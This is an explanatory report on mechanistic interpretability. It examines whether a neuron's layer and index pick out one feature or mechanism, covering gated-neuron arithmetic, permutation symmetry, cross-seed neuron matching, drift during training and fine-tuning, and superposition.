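# Does a neuron's layer and index pick out a single feature or mechanism?

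## What does a neuron's layer and index identify?

An artificial neuron is a unit in a neural network that takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a single output number, called its activation. A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, arranged in a stack of layers. A training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the network predicts its training data well. Nobody chooses what each neuron will respond to, so people have to find out after training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this by examining the insides of trained networks.

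Researchers refer to a neuron by its address, the layer and index that locate it in one particular set of trained weights. For example, "4e:55" is channel 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, and "L14:11888" is neuron 11,888 in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that L14:11888 is one of six neurons that together steer the model towards a word that begins with a vowel after "an".

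People tend to nickname the neurons they identify by layer and index. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, for example, refers to "the Titanic neuron" and "the Trump neuron". A nickname suggests that the neuron stands for one thing and does one job, which can seem natural because the layer and index form a single label for a single unit. Whether most neurons fit this description became openly disputed in late 2026.

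### The arithmetic of one neuron

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, a vector that researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Each layer contains attention, which carries information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The neurons in this report are the hidden units of the MLPs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 entries and each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, for a total of 458,752 neurons.

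Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the textbook form of an MLP as two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. For a single neuron it comes to this:

a = f(w_in · x + b)

Here x is the running vector at one position, w_in is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing. The function f is the nonlinearity, which was ReLU in the original transformer. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, a, is the activation. The neuron then adds a times w_out to the running vector, where w_out is its list of output weights. So w_in determines which inputs activate the neuron, w_out the direction in which it pushes the running vector, and a how far it pushes.

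A ReLU activation cannot go below zero, so a ReLU neuron either adds a positive multiple of w_out or adds nothing. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, therefore count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive. That rule fits ReLU neurons well, but most current models use a different kind of neuron.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

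Llama and OLMo use a design with the name SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close relative, GeGLU, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). In both designs each neuron has two lists of input weights instead of one. It computes two sums from the same running vector, g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x, and multiplies them after passing the first through a nonlinearity:

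a = silu(g) · u

The function silu(g) equals g / (1 + e^(−g)). It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative, so g works as a gate that lets u through or holds it back. As before, the neuron adds a · w_out to the running vector. But here u can have either sign, and nothing removes the sign afterwards.

If a neuron's gate is open with g = 3, silu(g) is about 2.86. The activation is then about +5.7 when u = 2 and −5.7 when u = −2, so the neuron adds 5.7 times w_out to the output in the first case and subtracts it in the second. If adding w_out makes words that start with a vowel more likely, the same neuron promotes those words on some inputs and suppresses them on others.

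| g | silu(g) | u | activation a | effect on the running vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | +5.7 | strong push along w_out |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 | strong push against w_out |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 | slight push against w_out |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | +0.28 | slight push along w_out |

The lower half of the table is a complication, because a closed gate still lets a small signal through and reverses its sign. This rarely matters for strong activations. Silu never falls below about −0.28, so with a closed gate u would have to exceed 20 in size to produce an activation of 5.7. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that a neuron's strong activations occur when g is above zero, with u positive about as often as negative.

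Each sign of the activation is a pole of the neuron. The two poles share a gate, but they do not respond to the same inputs. An input drives the positive pole hardest when it lines up with w_gate and w_up at once; to drive the negative pole it must line up with w_gate and against w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive this from the gradient, the direction in which a changes fastest. With the gate well open, the gradient is roughly u · w_gate + g · w_up. When g and u are of similar size, this runs along w_up + w_gate for positive u and along w_up − w_gate for negative u. They compared the prediction with 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, and the average directions roughly matched it. They also report that the two directions are close to perpendicular. (The inner product of the two is the difference between the squared lengths of w_up and w_gate, so it vanishes when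 those are equally long.)

Perpendicular directions can represent unrelated things, but they can also represent related ones. For example, a gate could open for text about temperature, with u positive for hot and negative for cold. The formula permits both cases, so we can only find out which one holds by examining the trained neuron.

Much of the recent work therefore divides the neuron at a given layer and index into smaller units. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat every neuron as two features, one per sign, with opposite output vectors. Cammarata likewise gives separate estimates for each sign. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their downstream influence at both ends of their range, above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd. Someone who applied Feldhus and Kopf's rule to such a neuron,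 and looked only at inputs with a positive activation, would miss one end entirely.

Large gate values matter too, at least in small models. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), suppressing the large positive gate values of trained SwiGLU models with 9 and 30 million parameters made them perform worse. But models of the same sizes could also learn with a gate that peaks and then falls back to zero. Large gate values are therefore important to networks trained with them, but not necessarily to all networks.

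### What an address leaves out

An address looks complete, like a serial number. In practice it depends on several conventions that the label does not show.

The most important thing the address leaves out is the checkpoint, the saved set of weights it belongs to. Shabalin and Piotrowski list the dimensions of eleven dense transformers (models that use every neuron for every token), and L14:11888 exists in five of them: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. These five neurons share only the label. A fine-tuned version of a model has the same shape as the original and similar but not identical weights, so somebody has to check whether a finding about L14:11888 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B carries over to the chat version.

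Papers also number layers differently. Shilov and colleagues search layers 0 to 29 of Llama-3.1-8B and leave out layers 30 and 31, so they count from zero, and their layer 14 is the fifteenth. Barez and colleagues number layers from one in their equations. A reader who counted from one when looking up L14:11888 would read the activation of the wrong neuron, in the layer below. In InceptionV1, "4e" is a block name rather than a layer number, and refers to the fifth block in the network's fourth stage.

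Researchers also choose which value to record. For a textbook neuron, they can record the sum before the nonlinearity or the activation after it. For a gated neuron, they can record g, silu(g), u, or the product of silu(g) and u. In the example above, a researcher who recorded silu(g) would see 2.86 on both inputs and conclude that the neuron treats them alike, while one who recorded the product would see +5.7 and −5.7. Shilov and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues, and Shabalin and Piotrowski all take the value after the nonlinearity. Shabalin and Piotrowski also attach a plus or minus to the neuron's number when they mean only one pole.

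Some databases give more detail. An entry on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the internal units of language models, lists its reading point as "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre", meaning the residual stream as it enters block 8. The entry describes an item from a sparse autoencoder, not a neuron. A sparse autoencoder is an added network trained to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. The page also lists numbers such as 723 and 459 under the heading "neuron alignment", but these are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. An index by itself could therefore refer to an MLP neuron, an autoencoder item or a residual stream coordinate.

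An address also covers many activations within a single input. A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 slides the same small set of weights across the image, so channel 55 of layer 4e produces a grid of activations, one for each position. "4e:55 responds to this photograph" is therefore short for a statement about some patch of the photograph, or about the maximum or average over all patches. Similarly, a transformer's MLP applies the same weights at every token, so L14:11888 has one activation for each token in a sentence. Shilov and colleagues use only the activation at the final token of each prompt.

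In mixture-of-experts models, layer and index alone don't identify a neuron. Each layer contains many separate small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a layer has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, each with 512 neurons, and eight of the routed experts are active per token. Identifying a neuron therefore also requires the expert's number or an agreed way to number the neurons across all the experts in a layer. On most tokens, most neurons have no activation because the model doesn't run the experts they belong to.

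### Three claims in one label

Suppose all these conventions are settled, and someone calls L14:11888 "the neuron for vowels after *an*". The phrase can imply three claims. The first is that the address always refers to the same unit. The second, the one-feature claim, is that everything that activates the neuron falls under one feature. The third, the one-mechanism claim, is that the neuron has the same causal role wherever it is active.

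A feature, in this sense, is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Barez and colleagues instead call this property a "concept" and reserve "feature" for a geometric structure in the network's activation space that both predicts the concept and causally influences it. They allow for concepts that humans cannot readily name, whereas Feldhus and Kopf define a concept as a human-understandable description of what the model has learned.

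Suppose a neuron is active on two sets of texts with no obvious connection. It has two features if a feature must have a name, but it may have only one if a feature can be a shared property that nobody has noticed yet. Tigges and colleagues argue in defence of neurons that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once one understands the computation they support. This is a fair point, but with enough ingenuity one can find something in common between almost any two texts, so the one-feature claim has content only if somebody says beforehand what would count as two features.

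A mechanism is a set of connected components in a network that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers often describe one as a circuit, a diagram whose nodes are the components and whose edges show how information flows between them. A neuron is at most one node in such a diagram, and the one-mechanism claim is that it plays the same role in every context where it is active.

When the weights are frozen, a neuron's layer and index always refer to the same unit, because its weight lists w_gate, w_up and w_out sit at a fixed place in a file. The neuron will compute the same g, u and activation each time the network processes the same text, apart from rounding differences. No experiment is needed to establish this, and repeating the measurement can't establish anything more. Even in an untrained network with random weights, L14:11888 gives the same activation whenever the network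 processes the same sentence, but there is no reason to think that it represents one feature or serves one mechanism.

Anyone who has a neuron's layer and index can look up its weights and study how they relate. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* sorts neurons into six classes by the angles between their gate, input and output weights. A "depletion" neuron, for example, removes from the residual stream the direction that its gate detects. But being able to examine the weights is not enough to explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* makes the general point that we know exactly the simple arithmetic each neuron performs, but do not understand why all that arithmetic results in the behaviour we see.

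Showing that a neuron corresponds to a single feature requires testing it on many different inputs, chosen without regard to what researchers expect, and checking whether all the inputs that activate it strongly are examples of the same feature. To show that it corresponds to a single mechanism, researchers need to change its activation in many contexts and check whether the effect on the output, and the route by which that effect reaches the output, stay the same.

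Either claim can also be true without the other. A neuron might be active only on the word "bank" in its financial sense, and later layers might use that signal to choose a verb in one sentence and a translation in another. That would be one feature and several mechanisms. Or a neuron might be active on unrelated texts and only lower the probability of a single word in all of them, in which case the one-mechanism claim would hold, in a modest sense, without the one-feature claim. Barez and colleagues in effect require both kinds of evidence before they call a neuron polysemantic, the usual term for a neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated features. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and interventions on it must affect the behaviour associated with each.

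Even a careful causal study may not test whether a neuron belongs to only one mechanism. Shilov and colleagues found their six-neuron group with an algorithm that places each neuron in a single group at any given setting. L14:11888 therefore could not have appeared in two groups at the same setting, whatever else it does in the model, and they note that a neuron may participate in several mechanisms. Their result shows that the neuron takes part in the "an" behaviour, but not whether that is its only role.

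### Why neurons are still a natural place to look

Although a neuron's layer and index guarantee so little, there is a reason to study individual neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described in any coordinate system, but the network's arithmetic singles out one system for the MLP's hidden layer. It does not single one out for the residual stream.

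We can rotate every vector in the residual stream, replacing x by Rx, where R is a rotation, without changing the model's predictions. To compensate, we replace every weight matrix W that reads from the stream by WR⁻¹, and every matrix W that writes to it by RW. A reading matrix then computes WR⁻¹Rx = Wx, so every neuron receives the same input as before. (The normalisation step at the start of each layer needs some care, but we can fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.) However, the number at coordinate 459 of the stream is now a mixture of many of the old coordinates. What a coordinate of the residual stream represents therefore depends on a choice of rotation that doesn't affect what the model does.

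The same trick fails inside the MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have sums of 1 and −1 before the nonlinearity, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). So a rotation here changes the function. Barez and colleagues call this sort of coordinate system a privileged basis, and call that of the residual stream non-privileged.

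A privileged basis makes it possible for a single neuron to represent a feature by itself, but does not guarantee it. The standard counterexample is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars, even though its layer has a privileged basis. There is evidence that language models make some use of this possibility. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with neurons, but show that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders, meaning that a similarly small number of units accounts for a given behaviour. This is a good reason to prefer neurons to random directions, but it is only indirect evidence that each neuron represents one feature, because a few neurons can account for one prediction even if each also contributes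 to quite different predictions elsewhere.

Even in a privileged basis, a neuron's weights can change without changing what the network computes. Doubling w_up and halving w_out doubles a gated neuron's activations but leaves its contribution to the layer's output the same, so an activation of 5.7 is high or low only relative to the neuron's other activations or its neighbours'. Reversing the signs of both w_up and w_out also preserves the function but swaps the positive and negative poles, so the sign identifies a pole only within a given checkpoint. The index is equally arbitrary, because shuffling a layer's neurons along with their weights leaves every prediction the same even though almost every address now refers to a different neuron.

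## Does the same address keep its role after retraining?

Retraining can mean running the same training for longer, fine-tuning a finished model on new data, or starting again from fresh random weights. Longer training and fine-tuning both start from the existing weights, so each neuron develops from the one already at its address. When training starts from fresh random weights, there is no such continuity, and a neuron's index carries no information about what it does. We therefore have to distinguish stability within a checkpoint, which frozen weights guarantee, from stability along one training run and stability across separate runs.

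### Two neurons can trade places

For example, a layer of two ReLU neurons might receive the input x = (3, 1). Neuron 1 has input weights (1, −1), so its activation is 2. Its output weights are (4, 0), so it adds (8, 0) to the running vector. Neuron 2 has input weights (1, 2), so its activation is 5. Its output weights are (−1, 1), so it adds (−5, 5). Together they add (3, 5).

If the two neurons exchange both their input and their output weights, neuron 1 adds (−5, 5) and neuron 2 adds (8, 0). The total stays the same for this and any other input, because the layer sums its neurons' contributions and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Exchanging the input weights alone changes the output.

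| | activation of neuron 1 | activation of neuron 2 | layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| original weights | 2 | 5 | (3, 5) |
| input and output weights exchanged | 5 | 2 | (3, 5) |
| only input weights exchanged | 5 | 2 | (18, 2) |

This is permutation symmetry. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, give the general form for a layer that computes W₂η(W₁x), where η is the nonlinearity and P is a matrix that reorders the neurons:

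W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP η(W₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

The first step holds because η acts on each neuron separately, so we can reorder the neurons before or after applying it. The second holds because Pᵀ undoes P. For a gated neuron, we have to move w_gate, w_up and w_out together.

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which can be numbered in 14,336! equivalent ways, and 14,336! has more than 53,000 digits. Each of the 32 layers can be renumbered independently.

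Training is equally likely to produce any of these numberings, because the usual initialisation draws every neuron's weights from the same distribution and gradient descent updates all neurons in a layer by the same rule. Shuffling the neurons' initial weights would therefore produce the same trained network with its neurons shuffled. Even if two runs learned exactly the same 14,336 neurons in layer 14, the chance that the "an" neuron would have index 11,888 again is 1 in 14,336. On average, only one neuron in the layer would keep its index.

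### Matching neurons by behaviour

Checking whether two networks learned the same neuron therefore requires comparing what the neurons respond to. The usual starting point is Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They took five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights, and ran 100 million tokens of text through each. For every neuron in one model, they computed the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron, in any layer, in each of the other four models, and kept the highest.

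With tens of thousands of candidates, a neuron's best match can have a high correlation by chance. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the search after applying a random rotation to each layer of the other models, which replaces the neurons with arbitrary mixtures of neurons. They subtracted the best correlation in this second search from the original best correlation, then averaged the difference over the four models to get the neuron's excess correlation. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeds 0.5, but concede that no principled threshold exists.

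In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. These shares are low even though the models being compared had the same architecture and training data.

Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations, and many fell into a few families:

- Unigram neurons are active on one particular word or word piece. A subclass responds to single letters, and 18 of the 26 English letters had such a neuron.
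- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma.
- Position neurons depend on how far into the text the token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to properties such as negation, plurals or verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as places in Canada or medical text.

Gurnee and colleagues also grouped neurons by their output weights. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raised or lowered the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years. One neuron in the last layer, L23.945, hardly changed the ranking of the possible next tokens but spread probability more evenly across them.

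A neuron's layer is less arbitrary than its index. Permutation symmetry only allows neurons to be reordered within a layer, and Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's best match in another model tended to lie at a similar depth. Knowing that a neuron was in layer 14 may therefore help a little in finding its counterpart in a retrained model, but knowing its index, such as 11888, would not.

Unlike the neurons in the GPT-2 models, gated neurons can be learned with opposite signs by two networks, because it is arbitrary which of a gated neuron's poles is positive. The two versions' activations would have a correlation of −1, so a search for the highest correlation would miss a perfect match.

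### What it takes to fix the index

One could try to design a network in which the index does determine the role. Bürgin and colleagues call this neuron identifiability, meaning that independent runs consistently assign the same features to the same neurons. The designs they analyse replace a trained weight matrix W with

F + D ⊙ W

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. F and D are part of the architecture and the same in every run, and training changes only W. Each neuron thus gets its own fixed weights, a row of F.

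Making the neurons formally different does not guarantee that each keeps its role after retraining. A designer could rule out exact swaps by setting F to zero and using D to block some of each neuron's inputs. But real inputs are correlated, so a neuron cut off from one pixel of an image can often recover the same information from other pixels and take over another neuron's role.

Making F large does work, because each role then needs small trainable weights in one neuron and larger ones in the rest. Bürgin and colleagues measure this with weight norm, the overall size of the trainable weights that a neuron needs to implement a given function. Suppose D is all ones, and two neurons have fixed weights (3, 0) and (0, 3). If the network needs one neuron with total weights (3, 1) and another with (1, 3), training only has to supply (0, 1) and (1, 0). The squares of these entries sum to 2. With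 the roles exchanged, it has to supply (−2, 3) and (3, −2), and the squares sum to 26. Training usually penalises large weights or otherwise favours small ones, so it tends towards the assignment with the smaller sum in every run. In an ordinary layer, where the fixed part is zero, the sum is 20 for both assignments.

The data also matter. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, the fixed weights of many neurons have nearly the same effect on them, so swapping neurons again makes little difference. Bürgin and colleagues can guarantee a minimum gap between the closest two neurons that contains the factor m^(−2/k), where m is the number of neurons and k is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. With 64 neurons, this factor is about 0.02 for k = 2 and 0.77 for k = 32.

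Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks, index by index, should only work if each index has the same role in both. When this was tested on networks with 64 neurons in the layer and large fixed weights, the averaged network was 46.4 percentage points less accurate than the original networks when k was 2, and 6.1 points less accurate when k was 32. On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, large fixed weights also made matching neurons by index almost as good as the best possible matching.

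The fixed weights limit what the network can learn. If they dominate, the neurons stay close to their random starting functions, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network of this kind cannot approximate certain targets well. Llama-3.1-8B has no such fixed weights, so nothing in its architecture ties a neuron's role to its index.

### Along one training run

Within a single training run, an index refers to the same neuron throughout, in the sense that each checkpoint's weights develop from the previous checkpoint's. How much that neuron's role changes during training is an empirical question, and the findings seem at first to conflict.

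Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the method of Gurnee and colleagues to five GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. More than 80% of neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. In the last two layers, 10 and 11, the figure was more than 90%, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable.

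This is good evidence that universal neurons stay universal, but weaker evidence that they keep the same meaning. A neuron counts as persistent if it still has a close match in another model. In principle, both neurons could have changed in the same way, or the first could now match a different neuron.

Nandan and colleagues also set the output of universal neurons to zero, and report that this shifted the model's predictions much more than zeroing non-universal neurons did, as measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). The effect was largest in the first layer. It is hard to know how far to trust this comparison, because the paper at one point describes the control as all the non-universal neurons. That would be about 95% of the network, and it would be very surprising if a model hardly changed without them.

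Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked much more closely at one run and found continual change. The run covered two trillion tokens of training for OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 MLP neurons. For each of 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop or the function "len", Wilam identified the construct's carriers, the 7,373 neurons (5%) that responded most to it compared with the same token in another role.

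The carriers kept changing for all 169 constructs, and only 14% of those at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end. Yet for the 16 constructs whose grammar dictates the next token, the model's loss at those positions stayed mostly flat over the same period, even though the neurons responsible for the predictions changed. Removing the current carriers hurt these predictions, but Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the old ones from that of removing random neurons.

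However, when a neuron left a construct's set, it later returned in 57% of cases, compared with 17% for comparable neurons outside the set. Wilam interprets this as a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, from which training keeps drawing a different sample. Turnover also slowed as training went on.

Wilam argues that these results are compatible with those of Nandan and colleagues because the two studies track different things, and this seems right. Nandan and colleagues follow the few neurons with close matches in other models, at widely spaced checkpoints, while Wilam follows which neurons belong to large sets with a sharp cut-off. There are 169 sets, each containing 5% of the neurons, so the average neuron belongs to more than eight and can leave one without taking on a new role overall. Wilam's evidence is also limited to one model, one run and synthetic Python prompts.

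Other work suggests that the answer depends on which neurons one follows. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the components behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia models start out diffuse and generally become sparser. According to Wilam's summary, the number of neurons involved falls from 555 to a few dozen, which then largely persist. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the output. The rankings had a median correlation of 0.94 in OLMoE and 0.84 in OpenMoE between neighbouring checkpoints, but only 0.34 and 0.45 between the first and last checkpoints of pretraining, so small changes evidently add up. These rankings don't measure what a neuron responds to, though, and a neuron could become more important while keeping the same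 meaning.

### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the case that matters most in practice. It usually changes the weights only a little, so we should expect most neurons to keep their roles, and much of the evidence fits this.

Zhou and colleagues found that the importance rankings before and after supervised fine-tuning had median correlations of 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, and that later stages of post-training changed them even less. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) used the output layer of Llama 3.1 8B to assign every neuron a most probable token, and 75.4% of neurons kept the same token in the Instruct version. One of them was neuron 1,442 in layer 26, a "dog" neuron. When the researchers raised its value to 145 in the Instruct model and asked the model for its favourite animal, it always answered with dogs. A matching token describes little of a neuron's role, but this intervention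 shows that at least one neuron still had the effect suggested by its base-model label after fine-tuning.

Similar results exist for more specific groups of neurons. *H-Neurons* (2025) found that neurons whose activations predict hallucinations in instruction-tuned models also predict them in the base models, and that fine-tuning changed these neurons' weights little. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tiny set of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse is largely in place by the end of pretraining. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found only small changes in neuron activation patterns in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5.

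Other studies found that many of the neurons relevant to a task changed after retraining. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared the 200 neurons most relevant to a task in base and instruct models. The two sets overlapped by 14.5% in Llama-3.2-1B and 29% in Qwen2.5-3B for naming capital cities, and by 19.5% and 12%, respectively, for subject-verb agreement. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) also found that the set of neurons responding to a given instruction changed markedly, with new ones appearing.

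Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. A neuron that falls from 150th to 250th place drops out of a top-200 list even if it does almost the same thing as before, but the fall barely changes a correlation over all neurons. The choice of prompts also matters. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations on web text but differed in the later layers on prompts that test instruction-following. It compared whole layers, not single neurons, but the result suggests that a check on web text could miss the changes that fine-tuning was meant to produce.

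A finding about L14:11888 in the base model is therefore a reasonable first guess about the chat model, but any check there should use chat prompts as well as plain text.

### Does a counterpart show that a neuron has one feature?

Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one feature. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A network has more features to represent than neurons, so only the most useful features get a neuron largely to themselves. Such a neuron will look much the same in any network that learns the feature. The remaining features share neurons, and each network mixes them differently, which makes the mixed neurons hard to match across networks.

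Their model also predicts how the number of matches grows with network size. If the importance of the r-th most useful feature falls as r^(−β), with β above 1, a network with N neurons has clean neurons for roughly N^(1/β) features. Dravid and colleagues tested this on language models of up to 30 billion parameters, pairing models from different families and counting two neurons as a match when each was the other's closest. The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a tenfold increase in neurons yields about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by about 60%.

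The matched neurons also became more selective with scale. In one test, Dravid and colleagues used the activation of a single matched JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. It scored 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. An unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09. The collection contained only code, so the test could not show whether the matched neuron responds to anything else.

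Recurrence therefore supports the one-feature claim without establishing it. A correlation of 0.7 between two neurons leaves about half the variance in each unexplained by the other, so each could also respond to other features. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar concern about near-duplicate neurons within one model, which may respond to the same common features but different rarer ones. The same could be true of matching neurons in different models. Two networks trained on the same data might also learn neurons that respond to the same mixture of features.

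The reverse inference, from no counterpart to no single feature, is weaker still. Gurnee and colleagues treat their figure of 1–5% as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for most network behaviours. But a neuron can lack a counterpart because the other network never learned the feature, or because it spread the feature over several neurons. (The dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn also vary with the seed.)

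Suppose one network has a neuron that is active on every year number and nothing else, while a second network has four neurons, each active on a different quarter of the years. If years are rare in the text and the neurons are simply on or off, the first neuron's correlation with each of the four is about 0.5. Subtracting any positive baseline brings the correlation below the threshold, so the search would class the first neuron as non-universal even though it picks out years perfectly.

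## Why do cats and cars activate the same neuron?

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and called it polysemantic. In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew that interpretation and proposed that the neuron detects a V shape. The dispute is partly about this neuron, but mostly about when different inputs count as one feature.

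### The evidence from 2020

Olah and colleagues relied mainly on feature visualization. This method starts from a meaningless image, computes how to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation, applies the changes, and repeats until a pattern appears. They regard the result as causal evidence, because everything in the final image is there to make the neuron more active. Photographs that activate the neuron show only a correlation. For 4e:55, the method produced cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

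They concluded that the neuron was not responding to a property that cats and cars share. If it responded only to a shared property, there would be no reason for whiskers to appear in the image, since cars have none. AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI safety, repeats this interpretation but adds that it is true as far as anyone can tell.

The same researchers had been confused by a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other. These neurons turned out to help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. The researchers usually found a simple explanation like this for a puzzling neuron, but 4e:55 was an exception.

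Olah and colleagues call a neuron that responds to several kinds of input polysemantic only if those inputs are unrelated. InceptionV1 has separate detectors for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right, and later neurons respond to both. Olah and colleagues call these later neurons multifaceted. The researchers judged whether cats and cars are unrelated by looking at the images.

Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

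A second case suggested why such neurons exist. In layer 4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that seemed to be mainly dog detectors. Olah and colleagues found this surprising because the network had already isolated the car signal in one neuron. They called the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

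### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed this idea with small models in which polysemanticity can be fully understood. A simple case has three features, A, B and C, and a layer with only two coordinates. Three directions cannot all be perpendicular in a plane, but they can be 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

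If the features are present with strengths a, b and c, the layer holds the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its strength. The first coordinate is a − 0.5b − 0.5c, and the second is 0.87b − 0.87c. So the first coordinate rises with A and falls with B and C, while the second rises with B, falls with C and does not depend on A.

A later layer can read a feature back by taking the inner product of this vector with the feature's direction. Each feature's direction has an inner product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others.

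| features present | vector | reading for A | reading for B | reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, a ReLU on the readings removes the negative values and recovers the feature perfectly. When A and B are both present, each reading is half the feature's true strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the layer's activations are the same as when none is present.

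With more features, the errors can be worse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that represent five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might be misread as "apple". Suppose five features lie 72° apart. If the first and third are present, each has a reading of about 0.19, but the absent second feature has a reading of 0.62.

Such errors matter little if features are rare. If each of the three features appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. Cats and cars fit this description fairly well, though a photograph that shows both might cause an error.

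The triangle's orientation determines which features each coordinate responds to. Rotating it by 30° gives A = (0.87, 0.5), B = (−0.87, 0.5) and C = (0, −1). The second coordinate now rises with both A and B, like a neuron that responds to cats and cars. But the angles between the features haven't changed, so if we rotate the reading directions too, we get the same readings. When no nonlinearity singles out the axes, as in the residual stream, it makes little sense to ask whether a coordinate is polysemantic.

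A nonlinearity on each coordinate changes this. If we apply ReLU to the coordinates of the original triangle, C becomes (0, 0) and the network loses it. If we first rotate the triangle by 45°, ReLU turns the three features into (0.71, 0.71), (0, 0.26) and (0.26, 0), which are all different. A network that needs all three features would do better with the second orientation, where each neuron responds to A and one other feature, so polysemanticity here is a property of the neurons themselves.

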